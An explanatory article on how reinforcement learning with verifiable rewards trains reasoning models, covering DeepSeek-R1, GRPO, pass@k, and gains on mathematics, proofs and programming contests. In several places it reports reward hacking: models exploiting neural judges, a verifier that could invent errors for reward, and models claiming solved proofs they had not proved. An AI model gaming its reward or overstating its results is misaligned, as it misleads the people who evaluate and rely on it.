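# What Reinforcement-Learned Reasoning Models Gained and Did Not Gain

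## What is a reasoning model and how is it trained?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On a competition algebra problem, an ordinary chat model writes a short derivation and a result, while a reasoning model may first write thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in which it tries a substitution, finds that it doesn't help, and starts again. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model.

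In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Scores in mathematics and programming rose steeply once developers adopted this method. Researchers still disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable. Much of that disagreement depends on what the model could do before reinforcement learning began, so the earlier stages of training matter as much to this question as the last one.

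### The training pipeline

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A model at this stage continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style.

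Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a narrower selection of data, often mathematics and code. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates curated examples, each a prompt with a good response. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and gets only a score for them, with no example to copy. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) puts mid-training and fine-tuning after pretraining in its exercise on building a small chatbot.

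Developers skip and repeat training stages, so the term "base model" can mean different things. Here it means the model before the reinforcement learning under study. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from purely pretrained models for mathematics. For programming and images it starts from fine-tuned models, as most open-source projects do, because applying reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models is unstable and works less well in those domains.

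A model's earlier training also affects how much reinforcement learning can improve it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the same reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model that is weak at mathematics, and on two versions of it that had been further pretrained on mathematical text. The original model barely improved, while the other two improved far more. The experiment covers only one small model and one subject, but it is direct evidence that gains from reinforcement learning can depend on earlier training data.

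### From prompting to reinforcement learning

Most of the ideas behind reasoning models are older than o1. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained verifiers, separate models that score candidate solutions to school mathematics problems, and used them to pick the best of many attempts. In 2022 Wei and colleagues at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples in the prompt lead a large model to write intermediate steps and answer more accurately. Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect the same year by just telling the model to think step by step. Neither prompting technique changes the model's parameters.

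STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, changes the model's weights. The model writes out its reasoning for each problem, a program discards any reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, and the model is fine-tuned on the rest before the cycle repeats. This is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one.

When OpenAI announced o1, it claimed that accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer, but it did not publish the training recipe. Two months later, Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in their report on the open model family Tülu 3. In January 2025, DeepSeek published two models, R1-Zero and R1, with their recipes, and most public research on the subject since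 then builds on them. Within weeks, OpenAI's o3-mini offered low, medium and high effort settings, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet let developers limit the length of the trace in tokens.

### How RLVR works

RLVR needs problems whose answers a program can check. One round of training then goes as follows.

1. The current model writes several attempts at each problem. Sampling is random, so the attempts differ.
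2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward: 1 if the final answer matches the reference or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning in between earns nothing by itself.
3. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of the better attempts become more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable.
4. The updated model makes the next round of attempts.

"Better" needs a standard of comparison. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, trains a second network to predict how much reward an attempt will earn, and compares the actual reward with the prediction. The second network is usually about as large as the model itself. It also has a hard task, as Guo and colleagues point out, because a long trace may later contradict its own opening. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, drops that network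 and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. If the rewards in a group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of an attempt with reward $r$ is

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The advantages sum to zero, but the update reinforces each correct attempt more strongly than it discourages each wrong one. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in an attempt that ends correctly is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

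If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but implementations typically add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are therefore zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight attempts succeed. Training signal comes only from problems that the current model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so Liu and colleagues treat the ability to sample at least one correct answer as a precondition for improvement. A larger group helps up to a point, but if a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 contains a success only about 15% of the time.

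Two further terms in the GRPO objective restrain the update. One clips the ratio between an attempt's new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive to move very far on a single batch. The other penalises divergence from a reference copy of the model. Liu and colleagues leave out this penalty. It is usually there to keep the model from changing so much that a learned reward model no longer scores it accurately, but a rule that compares answers stays accurate when the model changes.

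### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without worked examples

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base without first fine-tuning it on examples. They used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and following this format. They chose not to use a neural network to judge the reasoning because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

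Outsiders at first knew little about the problems used to train DeepSeek-R1, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent analysis, lists the sources of the training data as unknown. The revised DeepSeek paper describes the reasoning data as roughly 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, along with some bug-fixing tasks. The data contains no mathematical proofs, because a program cannot easily check them.

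Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. It took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000, assuming a rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes pretraining. Over the run, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the model was not rewarded for length. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found them five to seven times as frequent as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues call this an "aha moment" and take it as a sign that the model had developed reflection by itself. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to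 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The surge in "wait" came so close to this change that the two cannot be separated using a single run.

The algorithm may also lengthen traces for reasons unrelated to reasoning. In the form of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analyse, the update divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.58 is therefore penalised by 0.00058 per token if it runs to 1,000 tokens, but by only a tenth of that if it runs to 10,000. Among correct attempts, the same division favours short ones. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to very hard and very easy problems, because it multiplies the raw difference from the mean by 2 when four of eight attempts succeed and by about 3 when only one does.

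Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, traces still lengthened as the reward rose, but they did not keep lengthening after the reward began to level off, as they did under ordinary GRPO. Wrong answers were also much shorter. So some of the growth in length accompanies real improvement and some is an artefact. It is hard to say how much of R1-Zero's growth was an artefact, because the formula in DeepSeek's paper shows no division by length.

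### What the base model already did

Liu and colleagues then hosted DeepSeek-V3-Base themselves and tested it on 500 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions, which earlier sceptics had not done. The pretrained model already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking", and already proposed to check its work. R1-Zero did so more often. The increase in reflective words that DeepSeek measured is therefore better read as the strengthening of an existing habit than as the start of a new one. R1-Zero's answers to the same problems were not necessarily more accurate when they contained self-reflection.

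The model could have picked up the habit from its pretraining data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this data included a lot of mathematics and code, including reasoning traces, and some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. They say they did not add such material on purpose. The phrase "without worked examples" is therefore accurate only for R1-Zero's post-training.

The prompt can also distort the baseline against which gains are measured. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model used in many replications of R1-Zero, averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question, and 0.0% when they put the question in DeepSeek's template. Reinforcement learning that starts with the template will show a very large gain, but part of that gain is performance the model already had without the template.

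### What the further stages of R1 added

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was poor at general requests. To fix these problems, DeepSeek built R1 in four stages after pretraining.

DeepSeek first collected thousands of correct traces from R1-Zero, had annotators and another model rewrite them in a conversational first-person style, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the result. It then trained this model with RLVR, adding a reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model generated many answers to a large set of reasoning prompts. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base afresh on both sets. On that description, the final model learned from the first round of RLVR only through the text that round's model had generated.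 The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning, which combined checkable rewards with preference rewards from learned models of helpfulness and safety. It ran for 1,700 steps and used the preference rewards only in the final 400, because longer training on them raised the reward but lowered performance on programming contests.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each training stage. Their tests included IFEval, which measures whether a response follows explicit instructions about its form, and AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares open-ended answers with those of a reference model.

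| Model | Latest training stage | IFEval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RLVR on the pretrained model | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning on rewritten traces | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | RLVR with language reward | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RLVR plus preference rewards | 83.3 | 87.6 |

RLVR on its own raised the instruction-following score by only 0.3 points, from 71.7 to 72.0. Nearly all of the rest of the improvement came with fine-tuning and the mixed final stage. The AIME score instead dropped after the first fine-tuning and recovered with RLVR. Comparing the finished R1 with an ordinary chat model therefore measures the combined effect of all these stages.

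DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Training a model on traces that a stronger model generated is called distillation. DeepSeek did not train the smaller models with reinforcement learning, but people commonly call them reasoning models because they imitate the traces of a model that was. Later researchers often start their own RLVR from these distilled models.

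### Single attempts and repeated attempts

Reasoning models are usually scored by pass@1, the average share of problems they solve in a single attempt. Because results vary between attempts, careful evaluators average over many. DeepSeek, for example, sampled 64 answers to each AIME question. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, and it can be much higher than pass@1. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's early programming model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

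Making exactly $k$ attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$ of attempts at each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no success. With the eight attempts from before, two of them correct, and $k = 4$, there are $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ selections, of which $\binom{6}{4} = 15$ consist only of failures. Pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.25 and compute $1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$, but this is biased and on average comes out too low.

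The estimator assumes that the $n$ attempts are independent draws from the model on the same prompt and $n$ is reasonably large relative to $k$. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that apply the formula to the number of test cases in one submission, which is a different quantity. Scores also depend on sampling temperature, which controls randomness. For one version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied attempts are more likely to include a success.

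A high pass@k is also useful in practice only if someone can recognise the correct attempt. A fine-tuned version of Codex produced a working program for 77.5% of the problems within 100 attempts. When Chen and colleagues had to choose one program without running the tests, they took the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, and the figure fell to 44.5%. Other ways to choose, such as majority voting and learned verifiers, can also miss a correct answer among the attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore use pass@k to test which problems a model can solve at all, and do not claim that it measures practical usefulness. RLVR, by contrast, maximises pass@1 on the training problems, because the expected reward equals pass@1 when the reward is one or zero.

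A model can use more computation on a question by making more attempts or by writing a longer reasoning trace. Within one trace, later steps can use earlier ones, so the model can notice and correct an error, but it can also carry a mistaken assumption through to the end. Separate attempts are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, but the model also can't build on progress from one attempt in another. Thirty-two attempts of 1,000 tokens use as many tokens as one trace of 32,000, so a test that allows a reasoning model and its base model one attempt each may still give the reasoning model many times the computation.

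## How much did mathematics improve, and why?

Developers most often use AIME, the contest on which R1-Zero improved so much, to report gains from reasoning training. Each exam has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* compared o1 with GPT-4o, the company's chat model at the time. With one attempt per problem on the 2024 exams, GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 74%.

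o1 reached higher scores with extra computation at answer time. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts gave 83%, and having a learned scorer choose among 1,000 attempts gave 93%. A majority vote helps only on problems where the right answer is already the most common one, so it helps a weak model little. In the announcement's appendix, which gives GPT-4o's single-attempt score as 9.3% instead of 12%, the same vote raised it only to 13.4%.

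Voting therefore cannot explain the 62-point gap between single attempts. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of it, but OpenAI did not say whether the two models share a base model and did not publish a score for o1 as it was before reinforcement learning.

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, reports that R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024 over its training run. The 77.9% given earlier comes from the revised version, published in *Nature* that September. Both versions report 86.7% with majority voting.

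### Separating the causes

To isolate one cause, a comparison has to hold the others fixed. Each pair of AIME 2024 scores in the table therefore comes from models built on the same pretrained model, or even from the same weights. The Qwen3 scores come from the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025), and the Claude scores come from Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Both models can answer with or without a long reasoning trace.

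| Model | What changed | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, pretrained only | RLVR, giving R1-Zero | 15.6 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, fine-tuned on rewritten traces | RLVR, giving R1-Dev2 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, fine-tuned on long traces | RLVR | 70.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finished model | Thinking switched on | 23.3 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, finished model | Thinking switched on | 40.1 | 85.7 |

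RLVR added 62 points to a pretrained model but only 15 to each of the two models that had already learned to write long traces. The 15 points exclude the effect of earlier reinforcement learning, which reached both models through the traces they learned from. DeepSeek's rewritten traces came from R1-Zero, and the Qwen team generated its starting traces with QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model.

The 62 points may also overstate the gain. DeepSeek measured the starting score with R1-Zero's training template, which may have lowered it, as happened with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%. Measured from there, R1's 79.8% is a gain of 41 points. But DeepSeek had also fine-tuned the chat model on traces from an early R1-series model, so this comparison understates what reasoning training added. The measured advantage of reasoning shrinks further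 as chat models learn more from reasoning models. V3-0324, a March 2025 update of the chat model whose post-training borrowed from R1, scored 59.4%.

Turning thinking on or off does not change a model's weights, so the difference in score measures how much a long trace helps at answer time. The difference was 38 points for Claude and about 46 for Qwen3. This comparison does not show what the models would score without reinforcement learning, because the same training also shaped the weights that produce the short answers. Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 16.0%, only 7 points below the new model with thinking off. Most of Claude's improvement on this test therefore depended on the trace, but Anthropic did not publish enough about its training to show how the model learned to use the trace.

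Distillation can improve a small model more than reinforcement learning does, but it requires training a stronger model first. DeepSeek tried both methods on Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of RLVR, and 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples from R1's training. The Qwen team found a similar pattern with its 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.0% after a first round of distillation. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6%. Starting from the same 55.0%, a second form of distillation, in which the small model writes its own attempts and learns to match a larger model's token probabilities, raised it to 74.4% with about a tenth of the GPU time.

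The 32-billion-parameter experiment also gives a rough idea of how much the base model matters. Similar training took the much larger DeepSeek-V3-Base to between 71% and 78%, depending on the version of the paper, which is 24 to 31 points above the 32-billion-parameter model. The two runs were not matched, and the base models differ in size as well as pretraining data, so the difference cannot be attributed to better pretraining alone.

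Tools made a smaller difference on this kind of problem. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its small reasoning model o4-mini scored 92.7% on AIME 2025 without tools and 99.5% when it could run Python. The score without tools was already so high that the test could not have shown a much larger effect.

All these percentages are based on few problems. The two AIME papers of 2024 have 30 problems in total, so each problem counts for 3.3 points and a gain of 15 points means four or five more problems solved. The problems were also online before several of these models finished training, so the models may have trained on them. Such contamination is a more serious concern for MATH-500, an older set on which researchers have found direct signs of it.

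### Research-level questions with checkable answers

As scores on AIME approached the maximum, developers turned to harder tests. In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level problems whose final answers a program can check. The best model at launch solved about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

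The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the errors were spread evenly and each made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect model would have scored about 58% on the original set. A model that scored 5% still failed nearly all the valid problems, so the corrections can explain only part of the increase.

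This gain can't be divided among causes as the AIME gain can. The scores come from different models more than a year apart, which may differ in pretraining, reinforcement learning, reasoning budget and tools. Developers also tend to report their best configuration. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 for science and math* reports a score of 40.3% on the easier Tiers 1 to 3, with Python enabled and reasoning effort set to the maximum. OpenAI's earlier FrontierMath claim for o3 led to a dispute over how the company had obtained the score.

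### From answers to proofs

RLVR with answer matching rewards a correct final answer even when the argument behind it is flawed. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, therefore tested reasoning models on the March 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for complete proofs on six problems worth seven points each. The models attempted the problems shortly after the contest, which made contamination unlikely, and expert human judges graded the proofs.

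In the first version of the study by Petrov and colleagues, every model averaged below 5%, including DeepSeek-R1, which solved almost 80% of AIME 2024. The researchers soon added Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached about 25%, and the final version covers 11 models. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, but the judges found steps declared trivial without proof and general claims based on a few small cases. Some models put a final answer in a box even when the problem had no single answer, which the researchers attribute to training on boxed answers.

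Olympiad problems are also harder than AIME problems, so this comparison does not cleanly measure the gap between answers and proofs. Later in 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues collected more than 5,000 human-graded proofs in the *Open Proof Corpus* and compared proofs with final answers on the same problems. The proofs were correct less often than the final answers, by an amount that varied widely between models. The very low Olympiad scores therefore reflected both a lack of rigour and the difficulty of the problems.

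Four months after the USA contest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), solving five of six problems for 35 of 42 points. The contest's coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its own. Public models did far worse on the same problems. The commentary *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports a score of 11.9% for xAI's Grok 4.

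Neither company disclosed enough to show which change mattered most. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time. According to a forum post in the Lean community archive (2025), its model used no code, internet access or proof-checking software and had about as much time as the students, but nobody outside knew how much computation it used. An OpenAI researcher wrote, in a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, that o1 thought for seconds and the new model for hours. Google said that its system explored several lines of reasoning in parallel. It also said that it had trained the model on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems.

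OpenAI's model also gave no answer to the sixth problem. Team members Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu described this to Scientific American as progress against confident false claims, which had been the most common failing in the USA contest.

Outsiders soon showed that a better harness could achieve much of the same improvement. MathArena, the project behind *Proof or Bluff?*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about 31% on the IMO problems, even after selecting the best of 32 attempts at each. In July 2025 Huang and Yang had the same model write a proof, check it for errors and revise it in a loop that accepted a proof only after it passed several checks in a row. They reported correct solutions to five of the six problems. Since the weights did not change, the extra score came from checking and additional computation. The model could already find most of the proofs, though not reliably in one pass.

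DeepSeek built this kind of checking into the training of DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025). Shao and colleagues trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored as correct, partly correct or wrong. A second model checked whether the errors the verifier reported were real, so that the verifier could not earn reward by inventing them. They used the verifier's score as the reward for a model that writes proofs, and also rewarded that model for judging its own work accurately. DeepSeekMath-V2 too solved five of the six IMO problems, and with heavy computation at answer time it scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students. This is the clearest public evidence that reinforcement learning can improve proofs when the reward covers the argument as well as the answer.

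### The 722 manuscripts

Research problems have no answer key, and even establishing that a problem is open takes expertise. In October 2025 GPT-5 found existing papers with solutions to ten Erdős problems, and OpenAI staff announced that it had found solutions to unsolved problems. The keeper of the problem list had not known about the papers (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The following February an internal OpenAI model attempted the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI judged at least five of the model's proofs likely to be correct and withdrew its confidence in another after outside experts commented on it (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

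The next release, on 6 October 2026, was much larger. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and used one fixed procedure for most of the results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. By contrast, OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents for its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Most of the October results therefore did not depend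 on an elaborate harness. OpenAI has not described the model's training, so it is unknown how much reinforcement learning contributed to the results.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems posed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of failures too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without them, outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem the model fails on.

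About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that it matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed this match for the new results. The earlier Navier–Stokes solution raised a similar concern. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument.

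The other 58% depend on human readers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain serious errors. This is a reasonable working estimate, but it comes from one expert and not from an audit.

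Independent checking has been slow since then. In late November, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, had simplified his own work. But he said he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. It had still not passed review, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article.

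New claims are arriving faster than mathematicians can check the old ones. On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding that proof while five physicists examine it. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to obtain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers. 72news.ru relays a Russian newspaper's report that researchers have verified the proof, but it doesn't identify the researchers or their method, so the claim still needs confirmation from a first-hand source.

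## How much did programming improve?

Contest programming suits RLVR well because a judge runs each submitted program on hidden tests. Codeforces, a website that hosts live contests, rates people and problems on a single scale, so that a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) simulated Codeforces contests that took place after the models' training data ended.

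| System | Codeforces rating | Share of contestants below it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11 |
| o1-preview, an early version of o1 | 1258 | 62 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi: o1 with more reinforcement learning on code | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi with its full selection procedure | 2214 | 98 |
| o3, early checkpoint | 2724 | 99.8 |

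The three o1-ioi rows separate the effects of training and selection better than the rest of the table, because OpenAI started from o1's weights. Further reinforcement learning on programming added 134 points. Choosing among many attempts, with no change to the weights, added 407 more, and 285 of those came from just discarding programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement.

### Choosing what to submit

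OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 600 points in total. Each problem has several separately scored subtasks, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs and a set of random test inputs. Separate software grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on all these inputs and ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. It then submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks. OpenAI had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.

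The system scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. Fifty random submissions per problem would have earned 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So the model had already written programs good enough for gold, but the selection procedure didn't include them among the 50 submissions.

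o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions each. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. That is still a selection rule, but it contains no knowledge of programming contests. o3 did more of the checking within its own trace. It often wrote a slow program that tried every possibility and compared the results with those of its fast solution. OpenAI says this habit emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone designing it. The comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, though, since OpenAI also gave this version of o3 newer training data.

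By September 2025 a model also chose which solutions to submit. At that year's world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams have five hours to solve 12 problems, OpenAI's system solved all 12, one more than the best human team. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model wrote the solutions, and the experimental model chose among them. According to the OpenAI statements that Willison quotes, 11 answers were right on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. The models could run code but had no internet access, and OpenAI had not trained any of them specifically for the contest. The system competed in a separate AI track with the same time limit and judging as the students, according to VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep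 Think solved 10 problems, enough for second place. The shared time limit did not ensure equal computation, since each team of three students shares one computer.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) gives a more recent breakdown for Nvidia's Nemotron models. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 130 points on the IOI 2025 problems. Fine-tuning on synthetic reasoning traces, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the score to 291. A procedure that repeatedly generates, tests and revises programs raised it to 468, above that year's gold threshold of 438.3. The extra computation at answer time added slightly more points than the training did.

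For the IOI in August 2026, the Nvidia team specialised a larger model by fine-tuning alone. Under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, the system scored 535.4 points. The human champion, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). A model can therefore reach the top of this contest without its own contest-specific reinforcement learning, if it can imitate good enough reasoning traces.

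### Problems that need a new idea

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, June 2025) gave a less flattering assessment, using 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests. The researchers captured each problem during the contest, before solutions appeared online, and olympiad medallists labelled it by the kind of thinking it required. Problems rated up to 2000 counted as easy, those up to 3000 as medium and the rest as hard. With one attempt per problem and no tools, the best of the 20 models, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones, and no model solved any of the hard ones.

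The zero is less of a surprise than it looks. Under the rating formula that Zheng and colleagues use, a contestant with rating $r$ solves a problem with rating $d$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-r)/400}}$$

Under the Elo formula, o4-mini-high's reported rating of 2116 gives it a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, and even less on harder ones. Every easy and medium score is a multiple of 1/71, which suggests 71 problems per tier. If the hard tier was the same size, the formula predicts less than one solved problem. A system at o3's reported rating of 2724 would have a 17% chance at 3000. The hard-tier result is therefore what one would expect from a steep difficulty scale, and isn't by itself evidence of a barrier that models can't cross.

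OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with code execution and repeated attempts. Zheng and colleagues found that allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the rating of the model's medium-effort version from 1793 to 2334. They attribute most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to tools but did not test this directly.

Models did best on problems that can be solved with a known technique or a systematic derivation. Most models' ratings fell below 1500 on game theory, greedy and constructive problems, where a short program is enough once someone spots the key fact. Models also missed edge cases. In one interactive problem, a program must work out a hidden expression by sending queries to the judge, but o3-mini-high wrote code that looked for the expression in its input.

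The medallists then compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model's programs had 34 more errors in the algorithm and 25 fewer in its implementation than the people's programs. They also failed the examples in the problem statement 45 more times, but o3-mini, unlike people, could not run its code before submitting.

Reasoning training helped more with some of these kinds of problem than with others. DeepSeek-R1's rating was nearly 1,400 points above that of the chat model DeepSeek-V3 in combinatorics and about 700 points above it on segment trees, a standard data structure. R1's advantage was among its smallest in game theory, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with thinking on than off. As on AIME, the overall gap depends on which chat model is the baseline. R1 scored 1442, compared with 557 for the original V3 and 984 for V3-0324.

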